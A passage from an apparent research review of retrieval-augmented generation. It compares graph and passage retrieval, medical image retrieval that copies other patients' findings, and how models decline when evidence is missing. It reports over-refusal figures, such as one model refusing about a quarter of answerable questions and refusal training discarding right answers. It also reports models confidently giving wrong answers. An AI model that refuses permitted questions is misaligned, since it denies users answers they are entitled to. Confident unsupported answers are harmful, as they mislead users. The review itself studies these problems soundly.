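| Passages chosen with a graph (HippoRAG2) | 63.0 | 61.0 |

Triples did badly partly because the graph was incomplete, containing only about 66% of the answers' entities. Adding the source text helped a lot, but the system still had to find that text through the same graph.

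Zhang and colleagues found much the same with a graph system for questions that draw on several documents. A language model compared pairs of answers and chose the version with source passages in 195 of 240 judgements and the version without them in 44. But removing the passages also cut the model's input to about an eighth of its length, so the preference could be due to the form of the evidence, the amount, or both.

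HippoRAG2's advantage of three points on HotpotQA is much smaller than the 17 points that Jonah and colleagues found on bridge questions. The two studies differ in scoring, models and mix of questions, but the amount of retrieved text probably matters too. Han and colleagues gave the model ten passages of about 256 tokens each, far more than the three passages of up to 500 characters that Jonah and colleagues used. With more text, plain search is more likely to include the second article, so the graph has less room to improve the results.

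*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results in favour of graphs. With Qwen2.5-7B, graph retrieval beat plain retrieval by an average of 27 points on three sets of questions that need several facts, including HotpotQA (46.7% against 19.0%). On three sets of more general questions, the average gain was only half a point. When the model could break a question into parts and search repeatedly, HotpotQA scores rose to 38.2% with plain retrieval and 58.6% with graph retrieval.

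These comparisons favoured the graph systems. Plain retrieval searched a full 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the graph systems searched only the far smaller set of documents supplied with the benchmark questions. Fan and colleagues also reported the best of five graph systems on each benchmark. Their results are good evidence that questions with several steps are hard for plain search over Wikipedia, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from the graph.

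*When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2025) offers a fairer case for graphs, since every system searched the same texts, either old novels or medical guidelines. On questions that required connecting several facts from the novels, HippoRAG2 scored 53.4% and the better plain system 42.9%. On simple facts from the novels, they were about equal, at 60.1% and 60.9%. On the medical guidelines, HippoRAG2 led by only 3.3 points on questions that required connecting facts. The researchers wrote the questions from relations they had extracted from the texts, so this test may favour graphs, as the cross-paper questions do.

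The results also show that finding more evidence doesn't always produce better answers. The original HippoRAG retrieved 87.9% of the evidence needed for the connected questions about novels, against 64.5% for plain search, but it answered only 38.5% correctly. Its prompts were about eight times as long as plain search's and less relevant to the questions. HippoRAG2 found less of the evidence (69.8%), but its prompts were almost as short as plain search's. Prompt length can't fully explain the original HippoRAG's low score, since Microsoft's GraphRAG used much longer prompts than either version and scored 50.9%.

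Studies like these can also disagree because they measure different things. Akarsu and Büyükçolak (2026), in *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability*, found that only 12% to 23% of the passages a graph search retrieved were relevant, but 48% to 65% of those the model then cited were relevant. Ranking systems by retrieved passages reversed the order given by citations. Judged by citations, graph retrieval tied with plain retrieval on few-step questions about aviation software requirements and did better on every group of questions in MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several steps.

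A graph may not be worth the extra time and money where plain retrieval already finds the evidence. In Han and colleagues' tests, preparing one collection took 135 seconds for plain retrieval and 7,702 seconds for a graph of triples. Zhang and colleagues' cheaper graph system still cost $0.41 to build and run on 120 questions, compared with $0.14 for plain retrieval. The judge preferred the graph system's answers on 58 of those questions and plain retrieval's on 15, with no consistent preference on the other 47.

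## Medical images and the conflict between retrieved and built-in knowledge

Retrieval carries an extra risk in medicine because a system that searches for help with a scan mostly finds reports about other patients. A report on a similar scan can supply a finding the model missed, but it can also cause the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Researchers have measured how often this happens and trained models to make this error less often. Their methods raise benchmark scores, though by much less on a newer model, and nobody has yet shown that they help patients.

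### Rare diseases in faces and scans

Many rare genetic diseases change the shape of the face. *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three general models, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B, could recognise such diseases from photographs. Each model listed 50 possible diagnoses per photograph and scored a hit if the true disease was among them. The study grouped the diseases by how many patient pictures a research database holds.

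| Pictures of the disease in the database | Hits, three models | Hits, random list |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more | 14.5% to 16.0% | 12.0% |
| Fewer than six | 0.6% to 0.9% | 8.2% |

The random list had an unfair advantage because the team drew it from the 581 diseases in the test, while the models had to choose from all diseases. But the models faced this difficulty in both groups, and they did at least 15 times better on the diseases with more pictures. The figures for the rarer group are based on far fewer pictures than its 3,864 test queries. The group has 306 diseases with at most five pictures each, or 1,530 pictures at most, so the team must have used many pictures more than once.

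The models seem to have made little use of the photographs. In a version of the test with suspicious features circled, five diseases made up 94.7% of Gemma's first guesses for the rarer group, although the five most common true diseases made up only 4.2% of the queries. Swapping in another patient's photograph lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether their answers were correct.

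The gap between common and rare diseases is less consistent in radiology. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave ten models 720 cases, half from a public teaching collection and half from the unpublished records of a Chinese hospital. Two radiologists, who did not know which model had written which answer, graded the diagnoses from 0 to 3, with less credit for a right diagnosis further down a model's list. On the teaching cases, all ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones when they had both the patient's history and selected images. The hospital cases gave mixed results:

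| Model | Common diseases (329 cases) | Rare diseases (31 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The models may have seen the teaching cases in training, but that can't explain why o3 and GPT-4o also did better on rare diseases from the hospital. There were only 31 rare cases, so chance could explain part of the difference. A disease that few people have also needn't be rare in a model's training data, since textbooks may describe it well, and it may look distinctive on a scan. The smallest models did much worse on the rare cases, which fits the finding that larger models retain more long-tail knowledge.

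A written patient history helps a lot. *MMRareBench* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 1,756 questions about 403 rare diseases, based on published case reports with the diagnosis hidden. Gemini 3 Flash scored 76.6 out of 100 on diagnosis and GPT-5 scored 75.9 when given the patient's history as well as the images. These scores may be too high, because the models could have been trained on the original reports. The benchmark includes no common diseases for comparison.

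### How a similar report misleads a model

In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5, an older general model, write reports on 100 chest X-rays. They gave it the X-ray alone, the X-ray with three reports on similar-looking X-rays, or the X-ray with three reports chosen to conflict with the patient's diagnosis.

| What the model received | Score for findings (F1) | Reports with a false finding that was in the retrieved text |
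|---|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 0.201 | 0% |
| With similar reports | 0.402 | 76% |
| With conflicting reports | 0.043 | 98% |

F1 combines the share of the model's findings that were right with the share of the true findings that it mentioned. Giving the model similar reports doubled this score, but in 76 of 100 cases the model also reported something that was in another patient's report and not in this patient's. A developer who looked only at F1 would see the improvement and miss this problem. Chance explains only a small part of the overlap with other patients' reports. When the team compared the reports written from the X-ray alone with the retrieved texts, which the model had not seen, they found the same kind of overlap in 18% of cases.

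The model often copied whole phrases. When it was given similar reports, 95% of its outputs contained at least eight consecutive words that were in the retrieved text but not in the patient's own report. In one case, it copied a statement that the patient's "right breast is absent".

Healthy patients were especially at risk because, for 24 of the 28 X-rays with no disease, the search returned at least one report of an abnormal scan. Idoko and colleagues think this is because the search network mostly compares anatomy and how the image was taken, rather than signs of disease. The collection had only 400 reports. LLaVA-1.5 has no special medical training, and it missed most true findings under every condition. A stronger system would probably copy less, but it would face the same problem if its search returned abnormal reports for normal scans.

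Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, tested whether medical models detect contradictions between a report and an X-ray but do not disclose them. They shifted the models' internal values in a direction associated with conflict, and separately made the models choose between two answers. Neither method got the models to disclose the contradiction. The models' attention to the image also fell when it did not match the report. The researchers conclude that a mismatch makes the models uncertain, not that the models are concealing a contradiction they have detected. If so, instructing a model to disclose conflicts is unlikely to be enough.

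### Right answers gained and lost

Comparing accuracy with and without retrieval shows only the net effect. To see how many right answers become wrong with retrieval, one has to sort the questions into four groups, by whether the model was right or wrong without retrieval and right or wrong with it.

The numbers for such a table are in Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *RULE*, an early study of this problem. The team used LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 turn existing reports into yes/no questions, such as whether a scan shows a pulmonary nodule. The system then retrieved reports on similar images. On IU-Xray, a set of chest X-rays, retrieval raised accuracy from 75.47% to 77.15%. Of the errors that remained, 47.42% were on questions that the model had answered correctly alone. For every 1,000 questions, that gives:

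| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 647 | 108 | 755 |
| Wrong alone | 125 | 120 | 245 |
| Total | 772 | 228 | 1,000 |

The net gain is 125 − 108 = 17 questions, or 1.7 points. Behind this small improvement, the model changed its verdict on 233 questions and lost about one in seven of the answers it had got right. (The calculation assumes that both published figures come from the same retrieval settings.)

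On MIMIC-CXR, a larger set of chest X-rays, the same calculation shows that the model gained about 107 correct answers per 1,000 and lost 192, so its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 67.4%. On Harvard-FairVLMed, a set of eye images, it gained about 192 and lost 160.

RULE counts every answer that is correct without retrieval but wrong with it as over-reliance on the retrieved text. This is too broad, because a small model can change a yes/no answer when its prompt gets longer, regardless of the added text's content. Repeating the test with irrelevant text of the same length would show how many answers change for that reason.

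*MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study by the same group, tested this more directly. The researchers replaced each eye image with a very noisy picture that had a different right answer, and selected the questions that the model then got wrong. When they added the report retrieved for the original image, the model gave the original image's answer in 55.08% of these cases, which it could not have got from the noisy picture. Some of the matches will be luck, as on any yes/no test, and relying on the report is reasonable when the image is unreadable. But a doctor would want the model to point out that the image and the report don't match.

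### Choosing how many reports to retrieve

Too few reports may leave out what the model needs, while too many bring in irrelevant or misleading findings. RULE chooses the number with a statistical test. For each candidate number of reports, the team measures the error rate *r* on *n* validation questions and asks how likely a result this good would be if the true error rate were at a chosen limit, *α*. When *r* is below *α*, one upper bound on that probability is

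p = exp( −n × [ r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)) ] )

Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the limit is 25%. If three reports give an error rate of 20%, p is about 0.0009. If eight reports give 23%, p is about 0.34. With ten candidate numbers and a 10% overall risk of accepting a bad one, each candidate needs a p of at most 0.10/10 = 0.01. Three reports pass and eight do not. (RULE also calculates a second bound and uses the smaller of the two, which gives the same result here.)

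With at least 90% probability, the error rate is at or below 25% for every accepted number. This guarantee holds only for new questions of the same kind as the validation questions, so it may fail at another hospital. Choosing the number this way raised accuracy on MIMIC-CXR from 67.4% to 76.5%, slightly above the model's 75.8% with no retrieval. Accuracy on the eye images rose from 66.2% to 80.6%.

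MMed-RAG instead cuts off the list of reports where similarity to the image drops sharply. If *S*ᵢ is the similarity of report number *i*, the system stops after that report when

ln(*S*ᵢ / *S*ᵢ₊₁) > γ

With similarities of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.60 and a threshold γ of 0.2, it keeps two reports, because ln(0.78/0.60) is 0.26.

This works only if more similar reports are more useful, and Idoko and colleagues found little sign of that. They divided their X-rays into four groups by the similarity of the best match. From the least to the most similar group, retrieval introduced false findings in 80%, 80%, 60% and 84% of cases. Their search network differs from MMed-RAG's, and they did not test a cut-off within each list, so the result casts doubt on the method but does not refute it.

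They also simulated a filter that keeps only reports whose diagnoses overlap with the patient's. It removed 61% of the misleading findings and none of the useful ones. But the filter used the patient's true diagnosis, which a real system would have to predict. When they used LLaVA-1.5's reading of the X-ray instead, the retained reports covered only 16% of the true findings, down from 60%. Filtering by diagnosis therefore requires a model that can already recognise most diseases in the image.

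### Training a model to weigh image against text

Both systems also train the model with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(G/G₀) − ln(B/B₀) ] )

*G* and *B* are the probabilities the model gives to the better and worse answers, and *G*₀ and *B*₀ are the same probabilities before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely and the worse one less likely.

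RULE's pairs come from the questions that the model got right alone and wrong with retrieval. Training favours the right answer over the one the model gave after reading the report. MMed-RAG uses three kinds of pair:

- The model should prefer an answer based on the real image to the same answer given with an unrelated, noisy one.
- When a report corrected the model, it should prefer the corrected answer.
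- When a report misled the model, it should prefer its original answer.

The table gives accuracy on the yes/no questions. In beam search, the model generates several possible answers at once and returns the most probable. It involves no retrieval or training.

| System | IU-Xray | Harvard-FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | 75.5% | 63.0% | 75.8% |
| With beam search | 76.9% | 80.9% | 81.6% |
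| With ordinary retrieval | 77.2% | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| RULE | 87.8% | 87.1% | 83.9% |
| MMed-RAG | 89.5% | 87.9% | 83.6% |

RULE beats the original model by 24 points on the eye images, but it beats the same model with beam search by only 6. On MIMIC-CXR, it beats beam search by about 2 points. IU-Xray is the only dataset where RULE makes a large gain that better text generation can't match.

It is also unclear what the training taught the model. RULE's component tests don't include the trained model without retrieval, so part of the gain may come from practice on the same kind of yes/no question. MMed-RAG's three kinds of pair target different faults, but each kind alone raised the model's combined score on IU-Xray by about the same amount (11.2, 11.3 and 12.3 points), which suggests that they may not each fix a separate problem.

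Some direct evidence suggests that the models relied less on the reports. In the test with noisy pictures, MMed-RAG reduced copied answers from 55.08% to 28.19%. Its measure of answers spoiled by retrieval fell from 43.31% to 8.38%, although the paper describes it once as a share of previously right answers and once as a share of errors.

The methods helped a newer model less. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *HeteroRAG*, re-ran both on Lingshu-7B, a medical model with higher baseline accuracy. On five sets of radiology and eye questions, RULE changed accuracy by −1.3 to +0.7 points and MMed-RAG by −1.8 to +3.0. On three sets of pathology questions, RULE raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points and MMed-RAG by 8 to 18. These figures could be too low, because researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than its inventors did.

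None of these results are clinical evidence. The questions came from existing reports and mostly had short answers, and no doctor used the systems to treat anyone. To know whether patients benefit, researchers would have to compare doctors' decisions with and without the system, including how often doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing its answer.

### A medical graph alongside passages

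HeteroRAG retrieves both similar reports and general medical knowledge. A trained model uses the image and the question to write separate searches for research articles, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and a knowledge graph. A graph search consists of a term and a relation, for example a disease and its treatment. The system fetches the term's definition and everything directly linked to the term, then keeps the links that best fit the relation.

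With all sources included, Lingshu-7B correctly answered 80.4% of questions in a radiology set, 86.0% in an eye set and 72.9% in a pathology set. This table shows how many points it lost when the team removed one source.

| Source removed | Radiology | Eye | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | 1.8 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Textbooks | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Research articles | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
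| Guidelines | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Reports on similar images | 5.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |

On average, the graph was more useful than the research articles or guidelines, about as useful as Wikipedia, and less useful than the textbooks. It adds something that the passages lack, but there is no sign that its structure makes it better than well-chosen text. Chen and colleagues did not test the graph alone against passages alone. The drop in score when a source is removed may also overstate how useful that source is, because the model had learned to work with all the sources together. With all five sources removed, it scored 74.2% on radiology, slightly less than a version trained to answer without retrieval (75.0%).

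Searching a graph is much harder when the search starts from a scan. In the medical half of MKG-RAG-Bench, where the graph is certain to contain the answer, Wang and colleagues found that the best search method returned 47% of the relevant facts in its top five results when the question named its subject. When an image replaced the name, it returned only 9%, compared with 64% for general-knowledge images. They suggest that medical images look too much alike. Retrieval raised GPT-5's exact-match score from 0.9% to as much as 23.5% on the questions with names, but only from 2.0% to 8.1% on those with images. HeteroRAG partly avoids this difficulty because its model describes the image in words before searching the graph.

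Developers can also build a graph into the model during training. In *KG-CMI* (2026), removing the graph component lowered accuracy on SLAKE's medical questions by only 0.54 points.

### Training on medicine or looking things up

Developers can train a model on medical images and text instead of having it retrieve medical knowledge. *MMRareBench* lets readers compare the two Lingshu models with Qwen2.5-VL, the general model family they were built on. All scores are out of 100.

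| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment plan | Comparing images | Choosing further tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.7 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 37.9 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 46.9 | 12.8 | 21.2 | 42.0 |
| Lingshu-32B | 49.8 | 14.2 | 8.7 | 36.9 |

Medical training improved diagnosis by three or four points at both sizes, but the larger model lost more than half of its score on comparing images. Ning and colleagues suspect that medical training uses up capacity that a model needs for combining evidence. They base this mainly on comparing medical models of up to 32 billion parameters with a general model of 235 billion, which puts the medical models at a disadvantage because they are much smaller. The pair of 32-billion-parameter models in the table is better evidence for their view, though it is only one pair.

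*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) also compares general models with medically trained versions of them. Medical training helped only with simpler diagnostic tasks, and the models often did little better than chance on tasks that required clinical knowledge. Small changes to the prompt changed accuracy substantially, so a gain of a few points on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

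Retrieval can still help medically trained models if the search is good enough. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) tested four such models on radiology questions without images. The models averaged 67% alone, 67% with an ordinary online search and 75% when they could search and reason in several steps.

Training is the natural way to improve skills that apply to thousands of scans, such as telling which images resemble each other. Chen and colleagues trained a search network on 1.1 million radiology images with their reports. It then ranked an image's own report in the top five 79.4% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the network they started from. Retrieval is better suited to supplying a particular fact, such as the usual treatment for a disease the model has already named.

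A model can learn little about a disease from only five known photographs, but a search can work with just one of them if it can detect the resemblance to a new patient's photograph. Song and colleagues describe GestaltMatcher, a specialised system that takes this approach to rare genetic diseases by comparing patients' facial features, but they did not test it against the three general models.

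## Wrong answers and refusals when the evidence is missing

A search can fail to return the answer because the source doesn't contain it or because the query was for the wrong thing. The model should then decline to answer, but models rarely do so without being told to. Models answering WorldVQA questions without retrieval were already far too confident in the wrong names they gave.

Strong models mostly decline to answer when the evidence is plainly absent and the prompt tells them to say so. They do much worse when the search returns something plausible, which usually happens when the search starts from a misidentified photograph.

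### A penalty for wrong answers

*CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Meta built for questions about everyday things, such as what a sofa costs on Amazon or whether a dryer will work in Europe. Of its 7,943 pictures, 79% came from smart glasses, so the subject is sometimes small, blurred or partly hidden.

A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1. The overall score is therefore the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The prompts tell the models to say they don't know when they are uncertain.

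This scoring can reverse a ranking by accuracy. With the same two sources to search, Llama 4 Maverick answered 44.1% of questions correctly and 40.9% wrongly, while the older Llama 3.2 90B got 30.1% right and 19.8% wrong. For every 1,000 questions, their points are:

Llama 4 Maverick: 441 − 409 = 32

Llama 3.2 90B: 301 − 198 = 103

Maverick gave 140 more right answers but 211 more wrong ones. It would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than 140/211, or about two thirds of a point. The one-point penalty is arbitrary, and someone asking whether a mushroom is edible would want a much larger one.

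GPT-5 with its own web search got 62.7% right and 30.5% wrong, for a score of 32.2. The smaller GPT-5 mini, using the benchmark's sources, got 48.7% right but scored almost the same (31.5) because it got only 17.2% wrong.

Retrieval can also do harm that accuracy doesn't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy was almost the same with nothing retrieved (30.9%) as with both sources (30.7%), but its wrong answers rose from 40.2% to 68.4% because it almost stopped declining to answer. In conversations of several turns, retrieval raised the same model's score from 10.9 to 19.6, so the harm may depend on the prompt or the kind of question.

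### What the graph and the web each changed

The first source is a knowledge graph with 68,000 images of 26,000 entities. The system compares the user's photograph with the stored images and returns the names and attributes of the closest matches. The second source is a collection of 800,000 web pages. A small model rewrites the question so that it makes sense without the photograph, and the system searches the pages using the rewritten question.

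This table averages the results of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested on single questions.

| Sources | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 34.6% | 36.9% | −6.1 |
| Graph | 23.8% | 26.1% | 50.1% | −2.3 |
| Graph and web | 39.0% | 35.8% | 25.3% | 3.2 |

The graph on its own made six of the nine models less accurate. Eight gave fewer wrong answers, though for two of them the drop was half a point or less. When the models did answer, the share of answers that were right rose only from 45% to 48%, so the graph seems to have made the models refuse more often without giving them much useful information.

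One reason is that searches of the graph often returned the wrong entities. The graph contains 93.4% of the entities the questions ask about, but a search with the whole photograph found the right one only 51.9% of the time. Cropping the photograph by hand raised this to 58.0%. The makers had deliberately added up to 30 images of similar-looking entities for each photograph. The graph also doesn't contain the answer to every question.

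The caution may have come partly from the prompt. When the graph was available, the prompt included an instruction to use a retrieved entity only if confident that it was exactly the one pictured. A test with a similar warning and no graph would show how much of the effect came from the wording.

Adding the web pages raised accuracy by 15 points, but it also raised the rate of wrong answers for every model, by 0.4 to 16.9 points. On average, the models were wrong about as often with both sources as with none. With both sources, they refused less and gave more right answers, but almost half of the answers they gave were still wrong.

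In an earlier, text-only version of the benchmark, *CRAG* (2024), adding a knowledge graph to web search raised accuracy with a similar or lower rate of wrong answers. The paper attributes this to graph facts being brief and precise. That is plausible for text questions, which can name their subject, but a search that starts from a photograph may retrieve precise facts about the wrong subject.

The systems did worse on less popular entities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to both the difficulty of recognising these entities and the shortage of information about them, but the lower scores don't show how much each contributes. Recognition is part of the problem, since scores fell by up to 37% when a photograph had no text to help identify its subject.

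### Absent evidence and damaged evidence

CRAG-MM can't show whether a model detects inadequate evidence, because the evidence differs from question to question. A better-controlled test removes or damages the information the model needs for a question it could otherwise answer.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) uses a benchmark called MM-AQA to test whether models can tell if the material they are given is enough to answer a question. About half of the benchmark's 2,079 samples are unanswerable. Some samples come from science and engineering questions with pictures, and the rest from questions about long documents. The models don't search for the material themselves, so the benchmark doesn't test retrieval.

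The table shows how often three models declined the unanswerable questions. The standard prompt allowed them to decline but didn't urge them to. The stronger prompt stated consequences for wrong answers.

| Model | Pictures, standard | Pictures, stronger | Documents, standard | Documents, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 17.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 2.0% | 53.5% |
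| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 37.9% |

The stronger prompt lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by only 6.5 points at most. So the models had some ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but the standard prompt didn't elicit it.

How often a model declined depended heavily on what was wrong with the evidence. With the stronger prompt and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 86.4% of document questions when the evidence was missing, but only 37.6% when the document contradicted itself. It declined 78.5% of picture questions when they asked for something the picture couldn't show, but only 26.2% when part of the picture was masked or cropped. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models decline when the gap is explicit and otherwise try to reconcile or reconstruct the evidence.

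Some of the masked pictures may still have shown enough for a good guess. Two models checked that the damaged questions were unanswerable, and people reviewed a sample, but the checking models came from the same families as the models being tested.

Having another copy of the model check the answer raised refusals a lot. With this check and the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 82.9% of the unanswerable picture questions. But its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 60.7% to 38.2%, so much of the improvement came from declining more questions, whether or not they were answerable.

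Large models do better on text when the evidence is missing. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, wrote questions about invented companies, products and people so the models couldn't answer from memory. They told the models to say so when the supplied passages didn't support an answer. GPT-5 handled 90% of the unanswerable questions correctly in Japanese and 93% in English, and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 95% and 97%. But Claude also refused 25.9% of the answerable questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. Only 60 questions were unanswerable, and 54 of those had no evidence at all, which is the easiest kind of gap to notice.

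A model may refuse without noticing that the evidence is missing. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three small models questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying pictures. Adding an instruction to refuse raised refusals by 18.4 to 45.2 points, depending on the model, the wording and whether the instruction came before or after the question. For the smallest model, a vague instruction to refuse anything that "should not be answered" worked better than one about insufficient evidence in the image. This suggests that the model was partly following the instruction to refuse rather than judging the picture.

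### Searches that clearly fail

If models notice explicit gaps, a search method that makes its failures obvious should lead to better refusals. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested such a system, LogicalRAG, in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*. The model writes keyword searches with AND, OR, NOT and exact phrases, and receives only passages that match. They compared it with a hybrid search, which uses both keywords and similarity of meaning and nearly always returns something related. Both systems used the same model and could search up to eight times.

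The team took 400 questions from each of three datasets and removed the gold passages from the collection. These are the averages:

| Response | Hybrid search | Logical search |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 76.7% | 82.8% |
| Wrong answer without support | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| Right answer anyway | 10.5% | 9.0% |

Unsupported wrong answers fell from about 154 to 99 out of 1,200, and fell on all three datasets, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The right answers probably came mostly from memory.

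Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to failed logical searches being easy to interpret. If several exact searches for a name return nothing useful, that is good evidence that the information is absent. A hybrid search keeps returning passages on similar subjects, which can make it seem that the search is getting closer to an answer.

This explanation fits the results on MM-AQA, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Logical search may also lead to more refusals because it finds less, even when the answer is there. With the gold passages available, it answered 59.5% of questions correctly on one version of the MuSiQue dataset, compared with 66.2% for hybrid search. On a full copy of Wikipedia, the two systems were equally accurate overall. Comparing how often each one declines answerable questions would show whether logical search helps the model detect missing evidence or just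 makes it refuse more often.

The test also used only text and no knowledge graph. A graph query can return nothing, just as a logical search can, so it might have the same benefit, but the experiment doesn't show this.

A graph query can also return nothing even when the graph contains the answer. *KERAG* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which J. K. Rowling books are related to magic. A program might turn this into a query for books by Rowling whose topic is "Magic". The query will find nothing if the graph has no "topic" attribute for books, or if the word "magic" appears only in their descriptions. A model that trusted the empty result would wrongly decline to answer.

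KERAG avoids this by retrieving everything connected to the entity except clearly irrelevant relations, then having a language model search the results for the answer. It scored about 7% higher than earlier systems on a measure that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. But such a broad search rarely returns nothing, so the model itself has to detect when the particular fact is missing.

### Training a model to decline

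Developers can also train a model to judge what it has retrieved. *VisRAG2.0* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that retrieves pictures of document pages. The model writes down the relevant evidence from each page, or notes that there is none, then reasons to an answer. Training rewards it for finding the right evidence and for replying "insufficient to answer" when a necessary page is missing.

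On ChartQA, a set of 1,250 questions about charts, the search found the necessary pages for 59.36% of questions. Before training, the model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) answered only 41% of those questions correctly. That is 24.32% of all questions, with another 35.04% answered incorrectly despite the right pages.

When the search failed, the untrained model mostly declined to answer. Its overall accuracy of 56.32% apparently counts proper refusals as correct. If so, it properly refused 32% of all questions, or 79% of those where the search failed. This could reflect good judgement or a general reluctance to answer, which would do just as well on failed searches. The 35.04% figure for incorrect responses does not count refusals separately, so some of those responses may have been refusals to answer from good pages.

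Training raised overall accuracy to 77.28%. Even if the trained model declined properly after every failed search, it must have been right on at least 62% of the successful ones:

(77.28 − 40.64) / 59.36 = 0.62

It also declined somewhat more often when the search failed, so extra caution alone does not explain the gain. But part of the gain may come from practice, since the training data included other ChartQA questions. Reading a chart is also quite different from recognising an obscure species.

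Results from the competition based on CRAG-MM are closer to evidence about rare things. A simple retrieval system built on Llama 3.2 11B got 35.3% of questions right and 43.9% wrong. A winning team that started from the same model got 29.3% right and only 9.6% wrong. About 75% of the answers its system gave were correct, compared with 45% for the simple system. The two results come from different test sets, but the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

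*DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes a prize-winning entry whose model was trained in several stages to say "I don't know". The paper lists fine-grained entity recognition among the remaining weaknesses, so a model can evidently learn to give far fewer wrong answers without becoming good at identifying specific entities.

Such training makes the model stop giving some right answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) proposes limiting this loss in advance to an agreed share of the questions that the model previously got right. Developers would then maximise correct refusals within that limit. This is more informative than a refusal rate alone, which a model can raise by declining everything.

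### True facts about the wrong thing

Knowledge graphs should make errors easier to detect than loosely related passages do, because a lookup either finds a fact or doesn't, and each fact is attached to a named entity, but whether they do depends on the type of error.

| Name the model gives | Does the graph have the fact for that name? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | The right fact |
| Right | No | Nothing |
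| Wrong | Yes | A true fact about something else |
| Wrong | No | Nothing |

The third row is the problem because a lookup can appear normal even when the model has misidentified the subject. For example, if a model mistakes Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City and looks up which city it is in, the graph returns Beijing.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 photographs of rare moths, of which the model names 600 correctly. The graph lists what the caterpillars eat for 70% of those, and for 90% of the species that the model names by mistake, since models probably tend to confuse rare species with better-documented ones. The model declines whenever the lookup is empty and otherwise repeats the fact. Leaving aside lucky matches, the result is:

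- Right: 600 × 0.70 = 420
- Wrong: 400 × 0.90 = 360
- Declined: 180 + 40 = 220

The empty lookups catch only 40 of the 400 naming errors. The other 180 empty lookups follow a correct name and show only that the graph is incomplete. If the graph had no gaps, the model would get 600 right and 400 wrong and would never decline. Its score under CRAG-MM's rules would rise from 6 to 20, but it would also give 40 more wrong answers, because a more complete graph makes naming errors harder to notice.

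These numbers are invented, but real systems have the same problem. When the Monster Hunter questions left out the monster's name, GPT-4o often started from the wrong monster, whose attacks were also in the graph. CRAG-MM's web collection deliberately includes pages about similar products, such as the Toyota RAV4 for a question about a Volkswagen Tiguan. A system that confuses the two can find a real price for the wrong car. The benchmark's overall scores don't show how many wrong answers arise this way.

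The closest controlled test is in text. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models the same questions with different sets of passages. In one condition, none of the five passages contained the answer. In another, one passage supported a false answer because Setiawan had replaced the correct name or other detail with a plausible alternative. For a question about who sang a certain song, for example, the passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

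When prompted to decline if the evidence was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when one passage was misleading. Of those latter answers, 63% repeated the false detail and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first made little difference. Larger models might do better, but their size wouldn't fix a flaw in the prompt, which tells models to decline if they don't have enough evidence when a misleading passage looks like enough.

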